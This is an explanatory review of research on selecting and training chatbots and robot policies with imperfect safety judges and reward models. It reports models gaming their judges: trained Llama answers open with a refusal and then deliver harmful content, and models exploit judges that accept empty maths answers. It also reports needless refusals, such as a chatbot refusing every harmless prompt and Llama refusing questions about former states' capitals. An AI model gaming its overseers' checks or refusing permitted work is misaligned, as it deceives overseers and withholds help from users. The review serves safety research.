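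The result didn't depend entirely on Llama Guard. With ShieldGemma 2B, a smaller guard classifier from Google, and Beaver as the ranker, the unsafe rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. When the pool held both safe and unsafe answers, Beaver picked an unsafe one 35% of the time. The rise is small relative to the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, and Wachi and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence.

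Part of such a rise can come from a change in which requests get an answer. With ShieldGemma, 14.2% of requests got no answer with one draw, compared with 1.3% with 256 draws. The requests that get an answer only after many draws are those whose answers rarely pass, and they may well be more dangerous. This change can't explain the gap between Beaver and Skywork, because both chose from the same pools.

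### The limits of classifier labels

In these figures, an answer counts as unsafe if the filter accepted it and the HarmBench classifier rejected it. Some of those disagreements must be the classifier's mistakes, and Wachi and colleagues don't treat its labels as the truth. If the classifier tends to flag long, detailed answers whether or not they are harmful, and Beaver tends to prefer such answers, part of the measured rise would be an artefact.

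As a further check, the researchers had GPT-5-mini grade the selected answers, giving the top score to safe answers that fully met a legitimate request and zero to unsafe or useless ones. When Beaver selected the answers, these grades also fell as the number of draws grew, while Beaver's own scores rose. This makes it less likely that the fall was purely a labelling artefact, but the grade combines harm with uselessness, so it can't show how much of the fall came from harm.

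The choice of grader can greatly change a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that put the request in a language with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when graded by keyword search, but 2.7% when graded by a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions. Keyword matching is crude, and the gap between two good classifiers would be much smaller. Still, an absolute rate such as 9.1% means little unless the grader is named, and comparisons under one grader are more trustworthy.

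In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each harmful request without changing its wording. The attack success rate was 100% when measured by keywords and 50% when measured by the Qwen3 grader. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) likewise found harmful answers to more prompts as it drew more samples per prompt, with most of the increase coming as the number of samples rose from small to moderate. Harmful answers do no damage if the judge rejects them, but a large sample will include them for many requests that look safe in an ordinary test with one answer each.

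### Putting a limit on the ranker

Since amplification comes from always taking the highest reward, one remedy is to take it less often. Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which draws one answer at random from those that pass the filter and gives higher-scoring answers better odds. The program first cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, so that no answer can gain from an enormous score. If *m* answers passed, it then selects answer *i* with probability

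max(0, *rᵢ* − λ) / (β*m*),

where *rᵢ* is the answer's reward after the cut-off and λ is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with rewards below λ have no chance. The developer chooses β. A large β makes the method close to a random choice from the pool, and a very small one makes it close to always taking the top score.

The proof implies that if the allowed rewards span a range *R*, no answer can be more than 1 + *R*/β times as likely as it would be under a random choice. In the simulation, *R* was 4, β was 1 and 2.5% of the pool was unsafe on average, so the unsafe rate couldn't exceed 12.5% however many answers the program drew. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%, even at 8,192 draws. With β at 0.02, the rate at 8,192 draws was 15%. Always taking the top-scoring answer from that many draws returned an unsafe one almost every time.

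The method doesn't identify which answers in the pool are unsafe, so it doesn't reduce contamination. It also gives up some of the benefit of a good reward model. On the real chatbot with 256 draws, it kept the unsafe rate closer to that of a random choice when Beaver ranked the answers. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for taking the top score. A developer who knows that the reward model ranks safe answers highest is better off without the method. It is more like insurance for a developer who doesn't know. Improving the filter or the reward model would address the cause more directly.

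### A robot test with exact safety measurements

Robot simulations avoid unreliable labels because the simulator can check whether a robot broke a safety rule. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulator in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* to test best-of-*n* with judges whose errors they controlled. The tasks involve no harmful requests, but they also test whether selecting with a faulty judge makes the output safer.

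The sampling model, π0.5, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces short sequences of arm movements. At each decision, it proposed up to 75 sequences. The judge, a physics simulator, predicted the next five control steps and gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The robot carried out the winning sequence before the process repeated. The study covered 60 combinations of task and difficulty, with ten attempts at each. Rule violations included touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand.

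The researchers gave the judge three kinds of error. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, or made it respond too strongly.

| Judge | Movements to choose from | Task completed safely | A safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
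| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

All three faulty judges did slightly better than no selection on both measures. Together they cut the rate of broken rules only from 10.3% to 9.1%, while the perfect simulator more than halved it. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, which gives a rate near 10% a standard error of about 1.2 points, so only the perfect simulator's improvement in safety is clearly more than chance.

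Some tasks got worse, which the averages don't show. On the hardest set of tasks near people, with the arm too strong in the simulation, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised the rate of broken rules from 10% to 18%. The pattern remained when the researchers extended this comparison to 18 attempts per task, with the rate of broken rules rising from 13% to 20%. On one banana-placing task, going from 5 to 50 candidates raised the rate from 40% to 80%, but that is a change from only four attempts in ten to eight. Khattar and colleagues picked out these cases after seeing the results, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

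Because the judge adds safety and progress together, it sometimes chooses a movement that it predicts will break a rule. A developer can prevent this by discarding every movement with a predicted violation and then choosing the one that makes the most progress, which is the same design as a safety filter followed by a reward model. When the researchers applied this method to saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions, the number of chosen movements with violations the judge hadn't predicted rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

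Some of that rise may come from harder decisions entering the count. The count leaves out decisions where the judge predicted a violation for every option, and there were 268 of these with 5 candidates and none with 75. But unpredicted violations also roughly tripled between 5 and 75 candidates under the two other kinds of error, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, and that comparison left out no decisions for this reason.

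Khattar and colleagues also tested soft selection, which picks a candidate at random with odds that grow exponentially with its score. It did better than always picking the highest-scoring candidate when they used 75 candidates and the best setting they tried for each error.

| Error in the judge | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft | Rule broken, top score | Rule broken, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
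| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose each setting from the same results, and no single setting was best for every error and both measures. Very soft selection lost most of the gain. Soft selection with two of the faulty simulators completed more tasks safely than always taking the top score with the perfect simulator, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to the judge's errors. Even a perfect simulator looks only five steps ahead here, and the movement that scores best over five steps isn't always best for the whole task.

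Finally, the researchers adjusted the weights on safety and progress for each kind of error and combined the new weights with soft selection. On the tasks near people where sampling more candidates had done harm, this raised safe completion to 86% with 75 candidates and cut broken rules to 4%. Across all held-out tasks, it helped slightly when the simulated arm was too strong but did harm when the arm was too weak, raising broken rules from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero, presumably because predictions that are off by 10 centimetres are little help in judging whether the arm will touch something.

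## Do models trained on an imperfect judge become safer?

The most direct evidence comes from two chatbots trained with a safety judge known to miss about one in nine harmful answers. Both gave far fewer harmful answers after training, but one also refused many more harmless requests. Training on a judge carries a risk that selection at run time doesn't, because it changes the model whose answers the judge scores.

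### From choosing answers to training on them

Gui and colleagues explain in their BoNBoN paper that, with unlimited data, a model fine-tuned on best-of-*n* winners would give single answers with exactly the same distribution as best-of-*n*, so it would also reproduce the judge's mistakes.

With limited data, the copy is much weaker. In the paper's experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on the winners produced a model only slightly better than the starting one. Training on pairs of best and worst answers used the data more efficiently, but it tended to shift probability to very long answers. This can happen because a model can satisfy that objective by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. Combining the two objectives worked best.

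*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models, using each to select answers both at run time and for training. The researchers trained both reward models on the same conversations, but penalised one for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. At run time, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers. Each also picked the best of 64 for a separate set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original language model on the selected answers. With the paraphrase-trained reward model, both methods produced answers that beat the original model's 60% to 80% of the time, according to a Llama 3 judge.

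The advantage of the better reward model seemed to shrink in training. Among answers of nearly equal length, its choices won 58% and 57% of comparisons with the other reward model's choices on two sets of prompts at run time, but only 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also measured general quality, and the better reward model was worse at safety, ranking 78.9% of safety pairs correctly against 84.6% for the other one. It was still slightly behind when the researchers reworded the pairs.

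Reinforcement learning can also use groups of sampled answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt, often eight, and the judge scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

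This makes rare successes count for a lot. Suppose the judge gives each of eight answers a 1 or a 0 and accepts a share *q* of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the weight of each accepted answer as

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets a weight of 2.5, whereas if it accepts seven, each gets 0.35. Training therefore strongly reinforces a harmful answer if the judge wrongly accepts it and rejects the rest. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

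### When the model moves towards the judge's errors

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on best-of-4 winners, then repeats the process with the new model. If each round copies best-of-4 perfectly, two rounds are equivalent to best-of-16 and three to best-of-64, because the highest-scoring of four winners is also the highest-scoring of the 16 answers they were chosen from.

In the earlier example, the judge ranks a harmful 1% of answers above everything else. Best-of-4 at run time returns a harmful answer 3.9% of the time, however long the developer uses it. A trained model would return one 15% of the time after two rounds of training, 47% after three and 92% after four. Real training copies best-of-*n* less exactly, but reinforcement learning repeats a similar process over hundreds of small steps.

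Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rates at which these two things happen to predict which type of bad answer a model would exploit first. They trained a small model on maths problems, using judges that sometimes accept empty answers such as a lone curly bracket. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first type to spread was the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first type correctly in only six of those runs.

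The starting model almost never produced these tricks on its own, so the researchers first added them to its fine-tuning data. Without that data, the model did not exploit the judge in 300 steps of training. It also never did so on easy problems, where correct answers earned most of the rewards. A judge's errors can therefore do little harm for a while if the model rarely produces the answers that trigger them. But the prediction covers only the first trick, and in several runs another one later became dominant.

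Judges can also accept ordinary mistakes that are fluently written. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths, using judges that couldn't see the correct answers. The judges accepted more and more of the answers, but average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. In the worst case, acceptance rose from 62% to nearly 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

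At the start of training, the judge in that worst case scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 76% of the time. If it had been equally accurate within each problem, using it to choose between two sampled answers would have raised the model's accuracy from 22% to about 31%. (The 33% above is higher than 22% because the model reached it by always choosing the most likely next word instead of sampling.) A judge can therefore be useful for choosing between two answers but far too weak to train on without restraint.

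Training with a stronger, 7-billion-parameter judge did less damage, leaving the same small model as accurate as it was before training. A KL penalty, which Wang did not use, might have limited the decline under the weaker judge. The judges don't fully explain the lack of improvement, because the small model made no detectable gain even when the correct answers determined its reward.

Training on an imperfect judge may be less effective for maths than for safety. Learning a new style of reply isn't enough to solve a difficult maths problem, whereas a model can become safer by learning to refuse, which most judges recognise easily.

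### Training chatbots on a safety judge

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial judge called Jev, which returns the probability that an answer is harmful. They counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%. Before any training, they checked Jev on a public set of answers with human labels. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers (11.2%) and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones.

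They then used Jev to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability of harm. For borderline and everyday prompts, it was one minus the probability that the answer was a refusal. In a second version, the reward for borderline and everyday prompts also included Jev's rating of the answer's helpfulness.

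The table shows results at the end of training, with one figure for each of two random seeds. HarmBench's classifier measured attack success, so this measure didn't rely on Jev's judgments. The harmless requests came from XSTest and the hardest part of OR-Bench. Another model compared answers to everyday requests with those of the original chatbot.

| Model and reward | Attack success, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Win rate against the original |
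|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | n/a |
| Llama, safety and refusal | 4.0%, 15.3% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 6.8%, 8.0% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | n/a |
| Qwen, safety and refusal | 5.3%, 4.7% | 10.0%, 20.8% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 24.4%, 10.4% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

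Attack success fell in every run, by about half in the weakest case and by more than nine-tenths in the best. The improvement wasn't steady. In the second Llama run, the attack success rate was 1.3% after 200 steps but 15.3% at the end. When the researchers used yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini instead of Jev's probabilities, one Llama run reached 73% after 100 steps, far worse than before training, and then finished at 7.7%. A developer who trains this way needs to test several saved versions of the model and choose among them.

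### Refusals and helpfulness

The two chatbots differed most in how they treated harmless requests. Without the helpfulness rating, Llama refused fewer of them after training than before, while Qwen refused many more. Qwen refused up to 77% of the OR-Bench requests, even though its reward penalised refusing harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues describe over-refusal on borderline requests as an open problem.

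Both chatbots also became less useful for everyday requests. Llama's answers shrank from an average of 444 tokens to 183 and 283 in the two runs, and the original model's answers won most comparisons. Adding the helpfulness rating largely reversed this. Llama's answers then beat the original's, and Qwen's came close. With the rating, attack success fell in three of the four runs, but the OR-Bench refusal rate also rose in three of the four.

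A reward based only on safety can do much more damage. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training Qwen3-4B with a reward for each output that the guard classifier classified as safe. In the mode without written reasoning, the model's safety rate rose from 64.7% to 100%, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a second reward that added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals, the model had a safety rate of 98.1% and refused only 5.3% of the time.

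Those safety rates come from WildGuard, a separate classifier. A much larger language model rated only 86.5% of the second version's answers safe, compared with 47.5% before training. Both sets of ratings show a large improvement, but they differ on how many answers are still unsafe.

Other developers have built the trade-off into the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI method that gives a high reward only when an answer is both safe and helpful. Safe alternatives count as helpful, so the model can still earn a good reward when it can't fully comply. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a safety score for harmful prompts and a general reward model for harmless ones. This gave a better balance between safety and refusals than using one general reward model for all prompts.

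### Concentration and escape

If a model learns to avoid only the harmful answers that its judge catches, the judge's own figures will exaggerate the improvement. To check for this, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3Guard score every answer during training but left its scores out of the reward. They then counted the harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed.

They distinguish two patterns. In concentration, training reduces the number of these confident false passes but reduces other harmful answers faster, so the false passes make up a larger share of the remaining harm. Users are still safer, although the remaining harm is harder for the same judge to find. In escape, training increases the number of confident false passes.

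The next table compares Llama's first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. Counts are per 1,000 answers to harmful prompts. The yes/no reward used the same judge but gave 1 to any answer with a probability of harm below 50% and 0 to the rest.

| Reward | Harmful answers | Confident false passes | Share of harm confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 103 → 30 | 14.8 → 5.4 | 14.3% → 18.1% |
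| Probability, run 2 | 139 → 40 | 17.4 → 13.0 | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 171 → 165 | 24.1 → 39.3 | 14.1% → 23.9% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 195 → 124 | 20.0 → 37.4 | 10.3% → 30.2% |

With the probability reward, confident false passes fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers in the first run. Their share of the remaining harm rose, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. The number of false passes fell in all 11 runs with a probability reward, across both chatbots, and seven of the falls were significant. The harm that remained tended to be more concentrated in false passes.

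The yes/no reward significantly increased confident false passes in both runs. Lee and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but this reward discards much of the information in the judge's probabilities. Suppose Jev gives a refusal a 1% probability of harm and a subtly harmful answer 5%. The probability reward is 0.99 for the refusal and 0.95 for the harmful answer. In a group of seven such refusals and one such answer, GRPO's scaling gives the harmful answer a weight of about −2.5 despite the small gap. Under the yes/no reward, all eight get a 1, so training doesn't discourage the harmful answer.

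In 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, all eight yes/no rewards were identical, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Lee and colleagues also point out that yes/no rewards vary much more within the remaining groups. But GRPO divides by that variation, so this difference should largely cancel out.

HarmBench attack success still fell under the yes/no reward, from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7% in the two runs. Benchmarks like this count harmful answers whether or not the training judge would have caught them. In the second run, confident false passes, the judge's worst errors, rose by about 17 per 1,000 answers during training, but other harmful answers fell by about 88, so the total fell.

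The evidence against yes/no rewards is limited. The researchers tested them only on Llama, and the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts. The change on those prompts was not significant under a second grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The second grader, gpt-oss-120b, did detect signs that Llama was evading the judge when that judge was WildGuard. With WildGuard supplying the probability reward, HarmBench attack success fell to 4.0% and 6.3% in two runs. But gpt-oss-120b detected more confident false passes in both runs, and the rise in one, from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers, was significant. Most of these answers opened with a refusal and then gave the user the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so a developer relying on it would have seen no problem. Llama's average score on StrongREJECT, where higher means more harmful, also rose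 from 0.018 to 0.046 in one run and 0.031 in the other.

### Human review and shared errors

To check the automatic graders, two people labelled 200 answers from the end of two Llama runs that used the probability reward with a stronger KL penalty. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had called unsafe or controversial. In their final labels, the reviewers judged only 13.3% of these harmful, with an uncertainty range of 5.0% to 23.3%. Among answers that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had passed, an estimated 0.1% were harmful.

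By this measure, Qwen3Guard's count of confident false passes was seven to nine times too high. If the same were true of the first run in the table, well under one answer in 1,000 would have been a genuine confident false pass by the end of the run. The review also weakens the case against the yes/no reward. Nobody checked the extra false passes in those runs by hand, so some of the measured rise may be harmless answers that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged.

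The human labels are also uncertain. The two reviewers' agreement was 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They never both marked an answer as harmful when the judge had confidently passed it. Many of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be cases where people also disagree about what counts as harm.

Other judges tend to miss these difficult cases too. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed before training, and WildGuard missed 16. If the judges' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have confidently missed only about three. Lee and colleagues also gave other models the ten confidently passed answers that were harmful according to the final human labels. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the rest.

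A common way to save money is to send only a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger model. This can't catch harmful answers that the cheap judge confidently passes, because they never reach the stronger model. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 93% would have cut the share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed from 11.2% to 1.9%, but it would have sent 63% of all answers to the second judge. In training, using GPT-4o-mini for Llama's uncertain cases did not clearly improve safety and raised OR-Bench refusals to 49.7% and 39.3%. In the human-reviewed sample, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful answers among the uncertain cases but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

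The fall in HarmBench attack success has the strongest evidence of these results, since it appeared in every run with Jev's probability reward on two chatbots. The evidence for the finding about concentration is weaker because it depends on automatic labels that people often rejected. All the results come from chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters and, for most rewards, two random seeds. Only Jev and WildGuard supplied probability rewards. Each run took about six hours on one graphics processor and updated a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, so longer training of a larger model could expose errors that did not appear in these runs.

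## What happens when the judge favours overly cautious answers?

A judge that prefers refusals makes a chatbot safer on harmful requests and less useful on harmless ones. The two-draw formula gives the size of both effects. Suppose a chatbot needlessly refuses harmless requests 10% of the time. When one of two draws is a refusal and the other is a helpful answer, the judge prefers the refusal with probability *b*. The user then gets a refusal with probability

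0.1² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × *b* = 0.01 + 0.18*b*.

| *b* | Needless refusals after selection | Compared with a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.4% | 36% lower |
| 0.5 | 10% | no change |
| 0.9 | 17.2% | 72% higher |
| 1 | 19% | 90% higher |

On a harmful request, the safe answer is usually a refusal, so the judge's pairwise accuracy *a* is roughly how often it prefers refusals, and *a* needs to be above one half. A good judge has to prefer refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for harmless ones.

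If the judge doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, *a* and *b* are equal, and selection can improve one rate only by worsening the other. With both at 0.8, choosing between two sampled answers would cut unsafe answers to harmful requests from 20% to 10.4% but raise needless refusals from 10% to 15.4%. Whether a request is harmless can't by itself rank two answers to it, but it determines which one the judge should score higher.

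### A judge that always prefers refusals

Suppose the judge picks a refusal whenever the samples include one. The chatbot answers harmful requests unsafely 20% of the time and otherwise refuses. It also refuses harmless requests 10% of the time.

| *n* | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 34% |
| 8 | below 0.001% | 57% |
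| 16 | below 0.001% | 81% |

Nearly all of the safety gain comes from the first few draws, but needless refusals keep rising. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, going from one draw to eight prevents 20 unsafe answers and adds about 4,650 needless refusals. Going from four draws to eight prevents about one-sixth of an unsafe answer, on average, and adds more than 2,200 refusals.

The table assumes that every harmless request is equally likely to be refused. Suppose instead that for one in five harmless requests, the chatbot refuses half the time, and that it never refuses the rest. It still refuses 10% of the time overall, but eight draws raise that only to 20%. Users whose harmless questions look slightly dangerous would almost never get an answer.

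### Raters who rewarded evasion

The people who label a judge's training data can teach it to prefer refusals. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the better of two replies at each turn. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

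Reward models trained mainly on one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other, so a judge trained mainly on harmlessness would probably have a *b* well above one half. Training on both sets largely solved the problem, and an uneven mixture affected larger reward models less.

Workers also continued each harmlessness conversation from the more harmful reply, so the data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge.

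The assistant from this earlier work often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

Researchers replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's verdicts. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to about ten written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of new answers using such principles. The researchers trained a reward model on those verdicts and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. They wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why. Crowdworkers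 found the new assistants less harmful than the earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness.

For this evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This removes the reward for evasion, but it also means the harmlessness score no longer measures harmlessness alone, because an evasive assistant loses points even if it never does any harm. The researchers say this is why the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels didn't outscore the one trained only to be helpful by a wider margin.

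### A chatbot that refused everything

Careful instructions to annotators don't guarantee a balanced judge. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI asked experienced annotators to collect four varied answers to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7. The first chatbot trained with these ratings got a perfect safety score, but it also refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

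The cause was a shortage of badly rated refusals. Only a third of the data for harmless prompts contained one, so the reward model was trained on three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. Safety ratings made up only 1% of its training data, but this imbalance was enough to make the chatbot useless.

On harmless prompts, the faulty reward model gave refusals and helpful answers almost the same average score. If *b* was therefore near one half, choosing between two draws would have barely changed the refusal rate. Reinforcement learning did far more damage, presumably because refusing raised the reward substantially on harmful prompts and barely lowered it on harmless ones. Developers often mix harmless prompts into safety training to prevent a collapse into strict refusals, as *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* does, but this works only if the judge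 gives needless refusals lower scores.

The researchers repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal. The chatbot trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything, but it still refused a harmless request to explain the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

### Turning written rules into a reward

Mu and colleagues then tried putting the annotators' rules directly into the reward. A written policy assigns each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal for people who talk about harming themselves, or full help. The researchers broke good and bad behaviour down into yes-or-no statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology, criticises the user or includes disallowed content. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The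 reward is

total reward = helpfulness score + Σ *wᵢφᵢ*.

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Each φᵢ is a probability based on the grader's verdicts, and each wᵢ is an adjustable weight.

To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with disallowed content. Each pair of a better and a worse answer adds a penalty of

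max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer),

and the fitting procedure makes the sum of the penalties as small as it can. Suppose the helpfulness model scores bomb-making instructions at 2.0 and a refusal at 0.5. Without the rules, the penalty is 2.5, and it disappears only when the rules favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points. On harmless requests, the same procedure makes the rules count against refusals.

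Each type of response needs only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to tune the grader's instructions.

They compared three chatbots about the size of GPT-4. One learned from helpfulness data alone, another also used the corrected human safety ratings, and the third used the rules. Members of the research team labelled answers to 353 prompts without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Automatic graders checked answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and to harmless prompts from XSTest.

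| Safety training | Disallowed content, human labels | Needless refusals, human labels | Unsafe answers, WildChat | Needless refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Human ratings | 0% | 15.3% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

The WildChat column uses Llama Guard 2 and the XSTest column uses GPT-4. Other figures in the paper come from the same kind of yes-or-no statements as the reward, so they could repeat the grader's mistakes.

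The rules removed more than half of the disallowed content in the human-labelled test and added about one percentage point of needless refusals. Human ratings removed all of the disallowed content but added 13 points of needless refusals. Mu and colleagues combine the two rates into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for human ratings. Even the chatbot without safety training, at 95.8, scores higher than the one trained on human ratings.

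F1 weights the two kinds of failure equally, but many developers wouldn't. If we instead use a weighted sum of the two failure rates, the chatbot trained on human ratings does better once disallowed content counts more than about 4.5 times as much as a needless refusal. That weight is plausible for dangerous instructions, but probably not for a rude joke.

The rules could also correct reward models that favoured refusing too much. On a smaller chatbot, adding them to the reward model trained on human safety ratings cut needless refusals by about 16 percentage points. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data cut refusals by about 10 points and also improved safety. The fitting procedure helps because it accounts for the existing reward model's scores. When the researchers set the weights by hand, the chatbot generally refused more harmless requests than with fitted weights.

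Besides the reward, the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in training influences refusals, and changing it produced a clear tradeoff between safety and needless refusals. The method also needs rules that a grader can check easily, which are harder to write for something like essay quality.

### What a weaker grader gets wrong

Mu and colleagues also trained the smaller chatbot with graders of four sizes. Safety stayed about constant, while needless refusals fell as the grader got larger.

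The next table suggests why. A ranking error here means that the total reward put a worse answer above the ideal one.

| Grader | Accuracy on single statements | Ranking errors, requests to refuse | Ranking errors, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Even the smallest grader, which judged individual statements less accurately than chance, led to few ranking errors on requests that called for a brief refusal. The fitted weights probably helped by reducing the influence of statements that the grader judged badly. Ranking errors were about six times as common on harmless requests, where the reward has to separate a good answer from several kinds of bad answer.

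A cheap judge can probably still improve safety, because recognising a proper refusal of a harmful request seems to be easy. Its weakness leads instead to needless refusals. A developer who compared the four judges on safety alone would see almost no reason to pay for the largest one.

### How a judge's doubt becomes a refusal

A judge with no general preference for refusals can also cause them if it distrusts answers to one kind of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained chatbots based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Each chatbot received 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

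The main judge accepted many wrong answers at its default setting, and the chatbots learned to answer everything, so the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained chatbot's answers.

As a side effect of the main judge's strictness, Llama learned to refuse questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. Llama correctly answered twelve such questions among the 750 used in training, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. When tested on new questions after training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. It still named the capital of Kazakhstan. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

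To check that those few verdicts were the cause, the researchers copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers.

| Rejected, out of the twelve answers | Former capitals refused, Llama | Former capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

When a judge often rejected correct answers on a topic, chatbots trained this way learned to refuse nearly every question about it. Four strict judges accepted 13% to 45% of the chatbots' correct answers about former states, and 54% to 92% of those about present-day states. After training with these judges, Llama refused to name 89% to 98% of the capitals it knew for former states, but at most 6% of those it knew for present-day states.

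The reward probably explains the general pattern. Saying "I don't know" always earns 0.5, so answering earns less on average for any kind of question where the judge accepts fewer than half of the answers. Refusing is the better policy whether the judge accepts 45% of them or 13%. However, a simple rule based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

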